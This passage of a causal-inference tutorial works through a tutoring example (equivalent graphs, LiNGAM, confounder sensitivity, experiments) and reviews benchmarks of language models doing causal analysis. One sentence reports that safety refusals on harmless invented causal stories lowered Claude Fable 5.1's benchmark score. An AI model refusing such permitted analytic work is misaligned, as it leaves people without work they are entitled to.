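Three graphs fit the independences in the tutoring example. All three have the same arrows into the score and the award, but they differ in the direction of the arrows that connect tutoring to motivation and to practice. Those two arrows cannot both point into tutoring, because tutoring would then be a collider and the independences would be different.

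| Order of the three variables | Tutoring | Motivation | Practice | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation → tutoring → practice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Motivation ← tutoring → practice | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Motivation ← tutoring ← practice | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |

The effect of tutoring is therefore between 0.5 and 1.5. If we know that tutoring came before practice, we can rule out the bottom row and narrow the range to between 1 and 1.5. The award, which is the best single predictor of the score, has no effect in any of the graphs, so we can rule it out as a cause without knowing which graph is correct.

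*A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) notes that we need only the possible sets of direct causes, not every complete graph. This makes the method practical for problems with many variables, such as predicting the effects of switching off single genes. For tutoring, the possible sets are motivation alone, practice alone and the empty set.

The bounds depend on strong assumptions. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) lists a linear model, independent errors and no hidden variables. Sampling error is also a problem, because one wrong independence test result can produce the wrong set of graphs. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* warns that analysts who treat an estimated graph as the true one may use invalid controls without realising it.

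### Finding the direction of an arrow

Some discovery algorithms can find an arrow's direction when the noise is not normal. One is LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006.

Suppose that Y = X + e, and that X and e are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. If we regress Y on X, the residual is e, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the slope is 0.5 and the residual is 0.5(X − e). This residual is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0, so it depends on Y even though least squares guarantees that the two are uncorrelated. We can tell from this dependence that X → Y is the right direction.

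LiNGAM assumes that all effects are linear, that there are no hidden common causes and that at most one noise term is normal. With normal noise, the residual would be independent of the predictor in both directions and the method would fail. If these assumptions are doubtful, it is better to treat LiNGAM's output as one of several rival graphs than to base a single estimate on it.

### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

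When an important common cause may be missing, an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a convenient formula for this in 2020. Let a be the share of the treatment's remaining variance, after the controls, that the confounder would explain. Let b be the share of the outcome's remaining variance, after the treatment and the controls, that it would explain. The size of the bias is

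√[ab / (1 − a)] × (standard deviation of the outcome's residual / standard deviation of the treatment's residual).

In the regression of the score on tutoring and motivation, the residual variance of the score is 2. The variance in tutoring that motivation does not explain is 1, so the ratio of standard deviations is √2. If a and b are both 0.2, the bias is √(0.04/0.8) × √2 ≈ 0.32.

| Share of tutoring explained, a | Share of score explained, b | Bias | Effect if the coefficient of 1 is too high |
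|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |

A confounder would have to explain 50% of the remaining variance in both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole coefficient. Cinelli and Hazlett call this figure the robustness value. Unlike a p-value, it does not improve just because the sample is larger. They also define a version that allows for sampling error. With 100 students, a confounder that explained about 39% of each remaining variance would be enough for the 95% interval to include zero.

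We need knowledge of schools to judge whether such a confounder is plausible. For comparison, motivation explains 50% of the variance in tutoring and 20% of the variance in scores that tutoring leaves unexplained. A second confounder that explained the same shares would reduce the estimate to 0.37 but not to zero. This comparison is rough, because a missing confounder would also distort our estimate of how much motivation explains.

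### Running an experiment

If a school assigns tutoring by lottery, nothing else in the graph affects who receives it. Regressing the score on tutoring alone then gives the total effect, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. The analyst still has to leave practice and the award out of the regression and check whether students dropped out before the exam.

An experiment can also help choose between graphs. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* uses data on the National Supported Work programme, a US job-training scheme. A randomised experiment found that the programme raised annual earnings by $1,794, with a 95% interval of $554 to $3,035. To imitate an observational study, the paper compared the 185 participants with 15,992 people from a national survey. Regressions with every subset of eight controls gave an average estimated effect of −$1,153.

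In two of the paper's graphs, earnings in 1975 affect who joins the programme. The regressions these graphs allow gave estimates averaging $967 for one graph and $1,003 for the other, all inside the experiment's interval. A third graph has no arrow from earlier earnings to joining, so it also allows regressions without 1975 earnings. Those regressions gave estimates averaging −$900, all below the interval. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that earlier earnings must be controlled for. It could not distinguish between the first two graphs, which differ only in whether 1974 earnings also affect joining.

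### Language models as causal analysts

Many researchers now ask language models to analyse their data, but once someone has drawn the graph, an ordinary graph algorithm can choose the controls, as *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) notes. The paper also explains that asking a model several times and taking the most common answer can be a mistake, because several adjustment sets may be valid and the correct answers then split the vote. Checking each proposed set against the graph avoids this problem.

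Names sometimes swayed older language models. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave models data on a drink and its effect on health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. In the full benchmark, models did much better when they wrote code to analyse the data.

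*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve current language models stories that described invented causal systems, often with simulated data. All twelve recovered the causal graphs almost perfectly. They differed more in whether they recognised that some effects could not be calculated from the available variables. The table shows how often three of the models were right on tasks with a discrete answer, including those where the right answer was to decline to answer.

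| Model | Exam based on real studies | Harder exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on the first exam, and the researchers left stories that triggered refusals out of the second. The most common reasoning error was claiming that the graph identified an effect when it did not, usually because the AI relied on an instrument such as the vouchers above. An instrument is enough to identify an effect in a linear model, but not in the more general models that this benchmark allows. The AIs' 95% confidence intervals also contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, mostly because they were too narrow.

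Real datasets do not come with a description of the causal graph. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions about 139 datasets from research papers and textbooks. For each question, the model received the data and a description of the variables, and had to specify a research design and estimate the effect.

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
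| Included all the necessary controls | 75.9% |
| Left out mediators, colliders and other bad controls | 94.3% |
| Did both | 70.7% |
| Specified the whole design correctly | 37.9% |
| Gave an estimate inside the reference 95% interval | 83.3% |

GPT-5.3 omitted a confounder far more often than it included a bad control. The 37.9% figure makes the model look worse than it was, because 28 of the 108 incorrect designs used the wrong name for the type of effect in one kind of study. Another 24, all about the same home-visiting programme, treated observational data as a randomised trial. The benchmark also accepts only one design per question, although researchers could sometimes defend others.

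Code that runs can still give the wrong answer. *CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) checked 426 analyses in which seven models' code had run without errors, and 15.5% failed to produce an estimate within 50% of the reference value. In another test, nine models recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases, and in 51.5% when they were given the design. These rates are low partly because the test limited the length of answers and gave the models no chance to correct failed code.

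Language models do better with a fixed plan and suitable tools. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the true effect in nine of ten simulated datasets when it had software built for the task, and did far worse with a prompt alone. A researcher could reasonably ask a current language model to suggest missing confounders and rival graphs, run the regressions and check the code, but someone who knows how the data arose should still decide which graphs are plausible.

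### If nobody knows the true graph

Some researchers think asking for a causal graph is pointless because nobody knows the true one. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* describes a recent dispute of this kind. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg proposed rules for which regressions to include in a robustness check, such as controlling for every confounder and no post-treatment variables. In one application, only 1,152 of 92,160 regressions met these rules. Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas replied that researchers disagree about what counts as justified.

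Nobody can apply such rules without making causal assumptions, but analysts who refuse to draw a graph make them too. Anyone who reads every coefficient as an effect assumes that the other predictors block each predictor's back-door paths. Anyone who averages all possible regressions treats those that include mediators or colliders as if they estimated the same effect as the rest. A graph makes these assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute a particular arrow.

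Partial knowledge of the graph is also useful, contrary to the objection. A school that knows only that awards come after exams can rule out any effect of the awards on the scores. In the union example, the premium is positive under six graphs, though nobody knows which of them, if any, is correct. A more serious worry is that researchers will draw only the graphs that suit their conclusions. If they publish their graphs and data, others can add any that are missing. If plausible graphs give opposite answers and no experiment is possible, the data do not settle the question.

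### A model write-up

A school with data on 100 students could report the tutoring regression as follows, with tutoring in hours a week and the exam score in points.

> We wanted to know how much an extra hour of tutoring a week raises exam scores, including any effect through practice. We assume that motivation affects both tutoring and scores, that tutoring raises scores by making students practise more, and that the school bases its award on tutoring and scores. We know of no other common cause of tutoring and scores. We regressed scores on tutoring and motivation, which we measured before tutoring began so that tutoring could not have affected it. We left out practice because it is part of how tutoring works, and the award because it comes after the exam. The data include every student in the year, whether or not they had tutoring or won an award. We estimate that each extra hour of tutoring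 raises scores by 1.0 point (95% interval 0.7 to 1.3). To account for the whole estimate, a missing confounder would have to explain half of the remaining variance in both tutoring and scores. If our assumptions hold, tutoring's coefficient should be zero once we add practice to the regression, and we estimated it at 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3). The coefficient of motivation was also 1.0, but it leaves out motivation's effect through tutoring, so we do not interpret it as a total effect or conclude that motivation and tutoring are equally important. We report it in the appendix for researchers who need it to adjust other estimates.
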